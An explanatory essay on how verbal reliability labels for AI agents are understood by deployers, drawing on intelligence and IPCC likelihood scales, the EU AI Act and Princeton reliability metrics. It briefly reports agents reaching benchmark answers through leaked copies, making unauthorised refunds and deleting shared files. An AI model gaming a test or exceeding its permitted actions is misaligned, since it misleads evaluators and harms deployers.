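# Communicating AI agent reliability to deployers with verbal labels

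## What a reliability label is and where the evidence about it comes from

A reliability label is a word or grade, from a short ordered list, that summarises how dependably an AI agent performs. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling tools or changing records. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and decides how much to supervise it. Suppose an online shop wants a customer-service agent to handle refunds by reading each complaint, looking up the order, checking it against the refund policy and sending the money. The shop can let the agent work unattended or have an employee approve each payment. Its only information about the agent's performance is the vendor's statement that the agent is "highly reliable".

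A label alone gives a deployer too little to decide on. "Highly reliable" might mean that an agent gets nine refunds in ten right, or 999 in a thousand, which over 10,000 refunds is the difference between 1,000 mistakes and ten. The vendor can narrow this down by giving the label a band, which is the range of numbers it covers, such as a success rate of 80–95%. A cut point is the number at which one band ends and the next begins. A numeric anchor is a number or band shown to the reader next to the label to fix its meaning. Vendors may count successes or failures. The failure rate is the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that fail, or one minus the success rate. Some ordered lists of labels, such as the maturity ladder of the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describe an agent's or a system's stage of development instead of a rate.

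### From test results to a decision

In a hypothetical example, a vendor runs an agent on 500 test requests and the agent settles 460 of them correctly, a success rate of 92%. This rate doesn't reflect how serious each failure is, since a late refund and a payment to a fraudster each count as one failure. The vendor then chooses the label for the band that contains 92%. If the cut points are 80% and 95%, an agent at 92% gets the same label as agents at 81% and 94%, although the agent at 81% fails about three times as often as the one at 94%.

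Next the vendor attaches a word to the band, but people may not keep to an agreed list of words. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that intelligence analysts expressed uncertainty in a wide variety of language. They left out some phrases from the official lists and sometimes used phrases differently from the official advice. A vendor's sales staff may not even have a list, so there is little reason to expect them to be more consistent than analysts whose employers issue one.

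The shop's operations manager now reads "highly reliable." The label has no numeric anchor, so she supplies her own number, say one mistake in a hundred. She has calculated that above a failure rate of 3%, having an employee review the agent's work costs less than the mistakes do. That 3% is the shop's decision threshold, the failure rate at which its best choice changes. Her estimate of 1% is well below it, so she lets the agent work alone. Over the next 10,000 refunds, about 800 go wrong, when she had expected 100.

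The label in this story was true. The agent's success rate was inside the vendor's band, and later outcomes matched it. This agreement between stated labels or probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. The loss happened because the manager understood the label differently from how the vendor defined it. If she had known the band and used it, she would have chosen differently, because a success rate of 80–95% means a failure rate of 5–20%, which is entirely above 3%.

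### Three likelihood scales

No published experiment appears to have tested how deployers understand or act on reliability labels for AI agents. Most of the relevant evidence comes from fields where experts have long used standard words to tell decision-makers how likely something is. Researchers call these words verbal probabilities.

Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on how to express uncertainty. The CIA's Sherman Kent took up the problem of vague wording before 1976, and in January of that year the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to its judgements in two of its major product lines. British officials still issue a standard vocabulary, the Probability Yardstick, which Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) introduces the Yardstick to the people who receive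 assessments. The UK government describes the current version as splitting the probability scale into seven distinct ranges.

American intelligence analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually cited as ICD 203. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and has seven probability bands with two interchangeable terms for each. NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine has five bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has issued guidance on uncertainty since its Third Assessment Report of 2001. Its likelihood scale comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

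| US intelligence (ICD 203) | NATO (2016) | IPCC (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | no separate term | virtually certain: 99–100% |
| very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: above 90% | very likely: 90–100% |
| likely / probable: 55–80% | likely: 60–90% | likely: 66–100% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | even chance: 40–60% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
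| unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: 10–40% | unlikely: 0–33% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: below 10% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
| almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | no separate term | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The three columns define "likely" differently. An 85% probability is "very likely" to an American analyst and "likely" to a NATO analyst. At 58%, the American may still write "likely", while the NATO analyst has to write "even chance" and an IPCC author "about as likely as not". A reader who learned the word in one institution will misread it in another, even when every writer follows the rules. If agent vendors each define "reliable" for themselves, their customers will presumably have the same problem, with more scales to keep track of.

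In both the American and NATO scales, neighbouring bands overlap only at the cut points. Exactly 80%, for example, belongs to two American bands. This matters little for a forecaster's rough judgement, but test results can fall exactly on a cut point, as when an agent succeeds in 400 of 500 attempts. The American scale also stops at 1% and 99%, so it has no band for an agent that passes every test.

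The IPCC's ranges are nested, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely", and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy". "Likely" therefore means a probability of at least about 66%, with no upper limit. On a scale with exclusive ranges, it would also mean that the probability is below the "very likely" range. A nested label could be enough for a deployer who only needs to know that an agent meets some minimum, but a vendor could truthfully give the same label to two agents with success rates of 70% and 99%.

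Both ODNI and the IPCC distinguish likelihood from confidence, which reflects the amount and quality of evidence for a judgement and, for the IPCC, how consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", and ask IPCC authors to assign a likelihood only to findings held with high or very high confidence. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance.

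An agent's success rate and the amount of testing behind it are also easy to confuse. A vendor whose agent handles 46 of 50 test requests correctly can report 92%, and so can a vendor whose agent handles 460 of 500. But a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 81% to 97% in the small test and from about 89% to 94% in the large one. The agent in the small test could plausibly belong in the band above 95% or near the bottom of its own. "High confidence" on a product page might describe the success rate, the amount of testing or neither. By analogy with the IPCC's rule, an untested agent should get no grade rather than one in the middle of the scale.

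Elsewhere in the IPCC guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors with enough information state a probability range, or the whole distribution, *without* the terms in the scale. Intelligence analysts often have no frequency data, but a vendor who has run 500 tests already has a number. The vendor's label therefore needs some other justification, such as a buyer's need to compare many agents quickly.

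The existence of an official scale also doesn't show that readers understand it. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) observed that many organisations have such dictionaries of likelihood words, but that the dictionaries vary greatly and researchers have tested only a few. Official scales can also go a long time without revision. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) pointed out that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that it had been applied inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report. These fields are useful for thinking about agents because researchers have run experiments on the scales, in which people read the words and give the numbers they take them to mean. The readers are also in a similar position, since a minister with an intelligence report and a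 manager with a vendor's data sheet both have to act on a summary of work that they cannot redo.

### A forecast and a rate

The comparison is limited because a likelihood word usually describes one event, such as a government falling this year, while reliability is a rate over many attempts. Mastrandrea and colleagues define likelihood as an estimate for "a single event or of an outcome", and ODNI ties it to "an event or development". If an analyst calls an event likely and it doesn't happen, that one outcome can't show that the word was wrong. Checking the analyst requires many forecasts that use the same word, whereas an agent that handles refunds can make enough attempts in one busy month to test its label.

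Repetition also changes what a small chance of failure means. A single event given a 92% chance may well happen, and the forecaster then sees no failure. But an agent with a 92% success rate that handles 50 refunds a day has a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong on any given day, if its failures are independent. The deployer can expect failures and has to plan for their number and cost. Whether people read "highly reliable", said of thousands of attempts, as they read "very likely", said of one event, is an open question, so applying results about single events to agents is an inference. Medicine is closer on this point, because a leaflet that calls a side effect "common" describes a share of patients. So is reliability engineering, which measures failure rates over repeated use.

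A forecast normally specifies an event, but "the agent is highly reliable" doesn't specify the task or the setting, and the success rate depends on both. Suppose the agent with the 92% success rate was tested on a mix of 90% simple returns and 10% disputed purchases, and that it settled 98% of the returns correctly but only 38% of the disputes. In a shop where 40% of requests are disputes, the same agent would succeed 74% of the time, which would move it from "very likely" to "likely" on the American bands. A change in the shop's own systems, such as incomplete order records, could lower the rate further. A label therefore means little unless the vendor states the kind of task and the conditions it is based on.

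### What EU law requires providers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act will require some vendors to supply this kind of information. The Act's term for a vendor is "provider", which *Article 3* defines as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity.

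The main duty concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13*, providers must give deployers instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy that the system was tested and validated against and that deployers can expect, along with the metrics used. They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. In the refund example, a large share of disputed purchases would be one such circumstance. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. The Commission's text of *Article 15* repeats that the instructions must declare accuracy levels and metrics, and requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

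Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, specifies a metric or mentions verbal labels. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks, and the Commission is to encourage their development. On a plain reading, the label "highly reliable" would not meet the duty on its own, because it gives neither an accuracy level nor a metric. It might meet the duty if it appeared with a success rate and a description of the tests.

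The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force a week before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028. For these products, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 15, where the product legislation protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

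Many agents will fall outside this. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. Handling refunds for an online shop resembles none of these, so the shop's manager will probably have to ask the vendor for the agent's success rate or measure it herself.

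## What a single word has to summarise about an agent

The vendor called the refund agent "highly reliable" solely because it settled 92% of test requests correctly. A success rate measures only how often an agent fails. The shop would also like to know whether a request that failed today would fail again tomorrow, whether a badly typed complaint makes failure more likely, whether the agent gives any warning of a mistake, and how much a typical mistake costs.

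Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measures these separately, using twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

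A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The part of this that matters most to the shop is outcome consistency, or how far the agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, record the share *p* of attempts that succeed, and give the task a score:

$$\text{task score} = (2p-1)^2$$

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of its task scores, where a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that fails every attempt is therefore perfectly consistent. Another measure, pass^k, does reward success. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

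Suppose Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. A vendor who reports only average success rates would describe both agents the same way.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |
| Success in all of four attempts (pass^4) | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% | 90% |
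| Success in at least one of four attempts | 99.99% | 90% |
| Failures in 1,000 tasks, all left to the agent | about 100 | 100 |
| Failures if staff take the 100 tasks that Agent B cannot do | about 90 | 0 |

These figures assume that Agent A's attempts are independent and that the staff make no mistakes.

Agent B suits a deployer who can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. If it fails only on disputed purchases, for example, the shop can send those to an employee and leave everything else to the agent. Agent A is equally likely to fail on any task, so no such rule helps. Whichever 100 tasks the staff take, the agent gets about 90 of the other 900 wrong.

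The refund agent is closer to Agent B, because most of its failures were on disputes. Its overall failure rate is 8%, above the manager's threshold of 3%, but its rate on simple returns is only 2%. She could therefore let the agent handle simple returns unattended and leave disputes to staff, but she couldn't work this out from a single label for the whole job.

If nobody can spot the difficult tasks beforehand, Agent B makes as many mistakes as Agent A, and retrying its failed tasks doesn't help. When Agent A fails a task, a second attempt succeeds nine times in ten, so a shop that caught every failure and reran the request once would cut the failure rate to 1%. But the shop would have to catch each failure before the money left the account. Inconsistency can also do harm in itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical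 requests and denies it on the other two, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score also covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. An agent that varies the order of its actions is harder to audit, and one that costs fifty times as much on one run as on an identical one is hard to budget for. The researchers accept that some deployers want variety, for example in creative work, and suggest that those deployers leave actions out of the score.

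### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under changed conditions by the normal success rate and cap the result at 1. They do this for technical faults such as timeouts, for changes in the format of data and tools, and for rewordings of the request. If the refund agent's success rate fell from 92% to 69% when customers used abbreviations and made typing errors, its score for rewording would be 0.75. An agent that fell from 40% to 30% would also score 0.75, so the score means little without the success rate.

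Predictability concerns whether an agent's confidence is a guide to its success. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it succeeded. They sort the *N* tasks into *B* groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group, $\bar{c}_b$, with the share of its $n_b$ tasks that succeeded, $\bar{y}_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

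The calibration score is one minus this error. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 refunds and gets 48 right, or 80%. On another 40 it reports 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the score is 0.94. This score measures the calibration of the agent's own statements about single tasks. A vendor's label can be true of the agent's overall success rate even if those statements are badly wrong.

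If Agent A reported 90% confidence on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination. They pair each success with each failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. Uninformative confidence gives about 0.5. If Agent B discriminated well, the shop could send its difficult tasks to staff without first working out what they have in common. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

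Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. The formula is

$$\text{safety} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

where $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is one minus the average severity of the violations that do occur. The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

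Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because the worst violations are rare, so an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. Instead, they treat any fall in the safety metrics as a hard constraint. This is a good reason, but it also counts against their safety score, which is itself an average. An agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the most severe kind on 1% of tasks. The shop would want to see frequency and severity separately, as Rabanser and colleagues report them.

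### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer, looking up records and making changes such as cancellations and refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats and with a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge rule violations.

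The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. In late November 2026, the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed 15 agents, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The results are therefore not direct evidence about later models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The scores below come from the tracker's leaderboard, and the last column gives Rabanser and colleagues' findings about newer models.

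| Measure | Range over 15 agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 17–80% | much higher |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | little improvement |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81–1.00 | most already near the maximum |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76–0.96 | modest improvement |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | clear improvement |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
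| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 | clear improvement |

Most of these agents handle technical breakdowns better than changes in the customer's wording. More capable models are not always more consistent. Smaller models often match or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation, which is a concern for a shop that wants an agent to send money.

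The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, has a discrimination score of only 0.54. Its confidence is barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures, so a deployer could not use that confidence to choose which tasks to review. Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether estimates from repeated trials would give users a better sense of when to trust an agent than the agent's own statements do. They also call for user studies comparing numerical probabilities with categories such as high, medium and low confidence.

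The overall reliability score would make a poor basis for a label. It ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, and the agent at 0.69 succeeds on just 17% of tasks. Much of that agent's score comes from failing consistently and from failing about as often under changed conditions as under normal ones. A vendor who called every agent above 0.65 "reliable" would include this one. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend reporting reliability measures alongside the success rate.

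Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that reliability has improved far more slowly than success rates. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a score that starts near 0.7 has less room to rise than a success rate that starts at 17%. In *New Paper*, the researchers concede that slower progress is not necessarily slow in absolute terms, and that agents would reach full reliability in three years on a straight-line projection. They reject that projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

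The exact formula matters too. An early version of the outcome consistency metric mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the five results were not identical, an error that four outside readers reported. The corrected formula gives 0.36 when an agent succeeds four times out of five. *New Paper* reports outcome consistency of 30–75% from the old formula, so those figures are not comparable with the current leaderboard. Princeton also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test, for example by visiting websites that hosted copies of them, and it blocked the routes it found. A vendor's private test could have similar faults, and a buyer who sees only the label could not find them.

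These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the sampling error could be large with only 26 airline tasks. They are better evidence that scores on the four dimensions can diverge than of how any particular agent would perform in a shop.

### A rate needs a unit

Suppose a vendor advertises an agent as "99% reliable". If the agent completes 99% of its tasks, a deployer can expect ten failures in 1,000 tasks. But the vendor may mean that 99% of the agent's individual steps go right, such as looking up an order or filling in a form. If each task takes 50 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, the agent completes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its tasks and fails around 395 in 1,000. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.98% of its steps right.

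The steps in a real task are unlikely to be independent. An agent may notice an error and repair it, which would raise the completion rate above 61%. Errors may also cluster, as when one misread order number makes every later step wrong. At the same error rate per step, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors because the errors fall on fewer tasks. The 61% therefore shows how much a per-step rate can differ from a per-task rate, but it does not predict the agent's completion rate, which the deployer still needs to get from tests of whole tasks.

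Dependent failures are more dangerous when a deployer relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes. If each agent misses 10% of problems and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their miss rates can't be multiplied this way. In the worst case, the second agent misses everything the first one missed, and 10% of problems still get past both.

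Pan and colleagues also point out that incident reports seldom record exposure, which is how much work the system did, measured in hours or tool calls, for example. Without it, nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate. "Only three incidents this year" could describe an agent that handled a million refunds or one that handled thirty.

### The same agents on different tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance is uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, without human intervention, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs for problems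 and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

The 79% and 25% cover 1 August to 18 October and have no stated task length, so they are not a breakdown of the 46%. They still show how little one word could tell a research manager. On the American intelligence scale, 46% is "roughly even chance", 79% is "likely" and 25% is "unlikely". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company says it has met its target of building an AI "research intern", which can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction. A manager who took that description at face value might give the agent both jobs.

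The success rate also depends on who chooses the tasks. The rate for the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, but OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better delegation could both explain the rise. A deployer whose staff have not yet learned an agent's weak points can probably expect a lower rate than its developers get.

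### What has to accompany the label

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about applying the classical engineering definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, that it may receive requests nobody anticipated, and that the software around it keeps changing. Their argument is strongest for general assistants. A shop that uses an agent for refunds can list the types of request, the rules and the systems the agent uses, so the agent's vendor has little excuse for omitting them from a reliability claim.

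At a minimum, a label should come with the task, unit, setting, level of supervision and kinds of failure behind it. The setting includes the agent's version. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

Supervision changes what a success rate measures. OpenAI's 46% counts tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's finding that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but "leading" meant completing most of a task under human supervision, so the two percentages are not comparable. A figure can also change meaning when people repeat it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents OpenAI's 25% as agents failing 75% of such coding tasks. Some of that 75% may be tasks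 that an agent finished after a person stepped in, which a deployer with staff on hand might count as useful work.

How much reliability a deployer needs also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, *New Paper* suggests that unpredictable failures stop mattering only at success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%.

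Vendors also have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a shop's agent settles 820 of 1,000 refunds correctly, passes 150 to an employee because it is unsure, and gets 30 wrong. Its success rate is 82% if only correctly settled refunds count as successes. Pan and colleagues would also count justified handovers as reliable behaviour, which could raise the rate to 97%. Both figures are reasonable, but 82% reflects how much work the agent will save the shop, while 97% reflects how often it will avoid a mistake.

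The severity of an agent's failures needs to be stated separately from their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

For the refund agent, a vendor could fit all of this into a few lines: "Highly reliable on simple returns. In our May tests, version 2.1 settled 98% of requests correctly when order records were complete and no employee checked its work. Most failures were late payments, but one request in 500 led to an overpayment. Not suitable for disputed purchases." The manager could then compare the 2% failure rate with her 3% threshold and work out whether the shop can afford the overpayments.

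## How readers turn likelihood words into numbers

The shop's manager had to guess what success rate the vendor meant by "highly reliable". In similar tasks, researchers have asked many thousands of people to put numbers on words such as "likely".

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his own odds were 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

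Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the text and agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20:80 to 80:20, so they had not agreed on whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with a standard scale. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five grades between certainty and impossibility.

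| Kent's term | Probability | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points | 87–99% |
| probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent's scale has no term for 12–20% or 60–63%. He reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He also banned modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility".

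Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. He conceded their point that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chose the word.

### Stable averages

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought they might support a standard vocabulary. Even "certain" and "always" averaged slightly below 100%, at 95% and 98%.

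Mosteller and Youtz also found, as a rough rule, that adding "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, they will take "very likely" to mean about 85%. The IPCC's scale has a larger jump, from a lower limit of 66% for "likely" to 90% for "very likely", where the rule would give 83%. Readers who use "very" in the ordinary way may therefore take "very likely" to be weaker than the IPCC intends.

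"Possible" was the main exception to the stable averages. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) explain in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* that some respondents took it literally, as any chance from 0% to 100%, while others took it to describe rare events, as in "barely possible". Kent had noticed the same two uses. If half of a group reads a word as 50% and the other half as 10%, the average is 30%, even though no one in the group read it as 30%.

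For other words too, a stable average means that different groups contain a similar mix of readings, but two people in the same group may still assign the word very different numbers.

### Trained readers also disagree

In *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted* (Ott, 2021), 131 American-trained physicians gave a number or range for each of 27 words. Their average for "possible" was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so 12% and 58% were both fairly ordinary answers. For 22 of the 27 words, fewer than 30% of the physicians gave the most common answer.

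Exact agreement is a strict test, because it counts 70% and 75% as different answers even though they would often lead to the same decision. The physicians also saw the words without any context. The survey can't support Ott's conclusion that physicians misunderstand such words over 90% of the time, because the words had no author whose meaning they could misunderstand. It does show that physicians' readings vary widely despite their medical training.

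Willems and colleagues put 29 Dutch likelihood expressions into everyday sentences, for example about whether a hotel was fully booked. The numbers their 881 participants gave still varied widely, both among people who regularly did statistical work and among those who did not. But typical readings can be similar across groups. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and colleagues, 1986), the median values for 12 expressions were almost the same among physicians, medical students and other professionals.

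A much larger set of answers comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Kucharski published the data as *CAPphrase* (2026). The figures below are from an analysis by Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

| Phrase | Mean | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
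|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 94% | 95% | 90–99% |
| highly likely | 85% | 90% | 75–95% |
| likely | 73% | 75% | 60–85% |
| realistic possibility | 57% | 60% | 25–80% |
| about even | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| unlikely | 19% | 20% | 5–30% |
| highly unlikely | 9% | 5% | 1–20% |
| almost no chance | 4% | 2% | 1–10% |

The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and, as Thimons notes, highly educated, so the general public may interpret the phrases differently. Of the 19 phrases, "realistic possibility", which is similar to the one that embarrassed Kent, had the widest spread of answers. Its official British definition is 40–50%, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, but the median participant put it at 60%.

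Readers who seem to agree about a top reliability label can still expect very different numbers of mistakes. Thimons concludes that people agree well about near-certainty, because the answers for "almost certain" lie within a few points of each other. This is misleading for deployers. If managers read a reliability label the way these participants read "almost certain", most of their estimates of the success rate would fall between 90% and 99%. The failure rates would then range from 1% to 10%, a tenfold difference. The answers for "likely" span many more percentage points, but their failure rates range only from 15% to 40%, less than a threefold difference.

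### How readers in 24 countries understood the IPCC

None of these surveys compared readers' numbers with what a particular author meant, but the IPCC's published scale makes that comparison possible. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published in 2014. The survey covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses.

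Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". In one, the IPCC wrote that heat waves were very likely to continue to become more frequent. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One group saw the sentences as printed and could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other also saw the numerical range beside each term, which improved the results.

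In the group whose sentences had no numbers, only about 16% of best estimates for "very unlikely" fell within the IPCC's range, along with 37% for "unlikely", 38% for "likely" and 19% for "very likely". In every sample, the public read the statements as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which is called regressive reading.

Agreement was lower for the two extreme terms partly because they cover narrower ranges. "Very likely" covers ten percentage points and "likely" covers 34, so an error of the same size is more likely to take a reader outside the narrower range. The direction of the errors is more informative because it was the same in every country.

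Participants' own opinions about climate change might have influenced their answers, even though the question was about what the authors meant. But the survey also asked what the same four terms usually mean, without any sentence about the climate. Ho and colleagues used two methods to work out the best range for each term from the American answers. "Very likely" began at 65% or 75%, depending on the method, instead of the IPCC's 90%. "Very unlikely" went up to 15% instead of 10%. This suggests that people's ordinary use of the words explains at least part of the regressive reading.

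In both methods, "likely" also started below 50%, probably because the list of terms was short. Only four terms covered the whole scale and none meant "about even", so the terms on either side had to cover the middle.

Regressive reading also occurs outside climate science. *Imprecision and preferences in interpretation of verbal probabilities in health* (2021), a systematic review, found nine studies in which lay readers' estimates for the probability terms on drug labels were far higher than the European Commission's definitions.

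### A shifted average and a wide spread

A group of readers can misunderstand a word in two ways. Their average reading can differ from the intended number, or they can disagree with one another. If the author means *d* and each reader's number is *r*, with an average of $\bar{r}$, the average squared error is the sum of the two:

$$\text{average of }(r-d)^2 = (\bar{r}-d)^2 + \text{variance of }r$$

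Suppose a vendor uses "highly reliable" to mean a 92% success rate. If two managers both read it as 85%, they agree with each other, but their average is seven points too low. If one reads it as 85% and the other as 99%, their average is correct, but each manager is still off by seven points. The average squared error is 49 in both cases.

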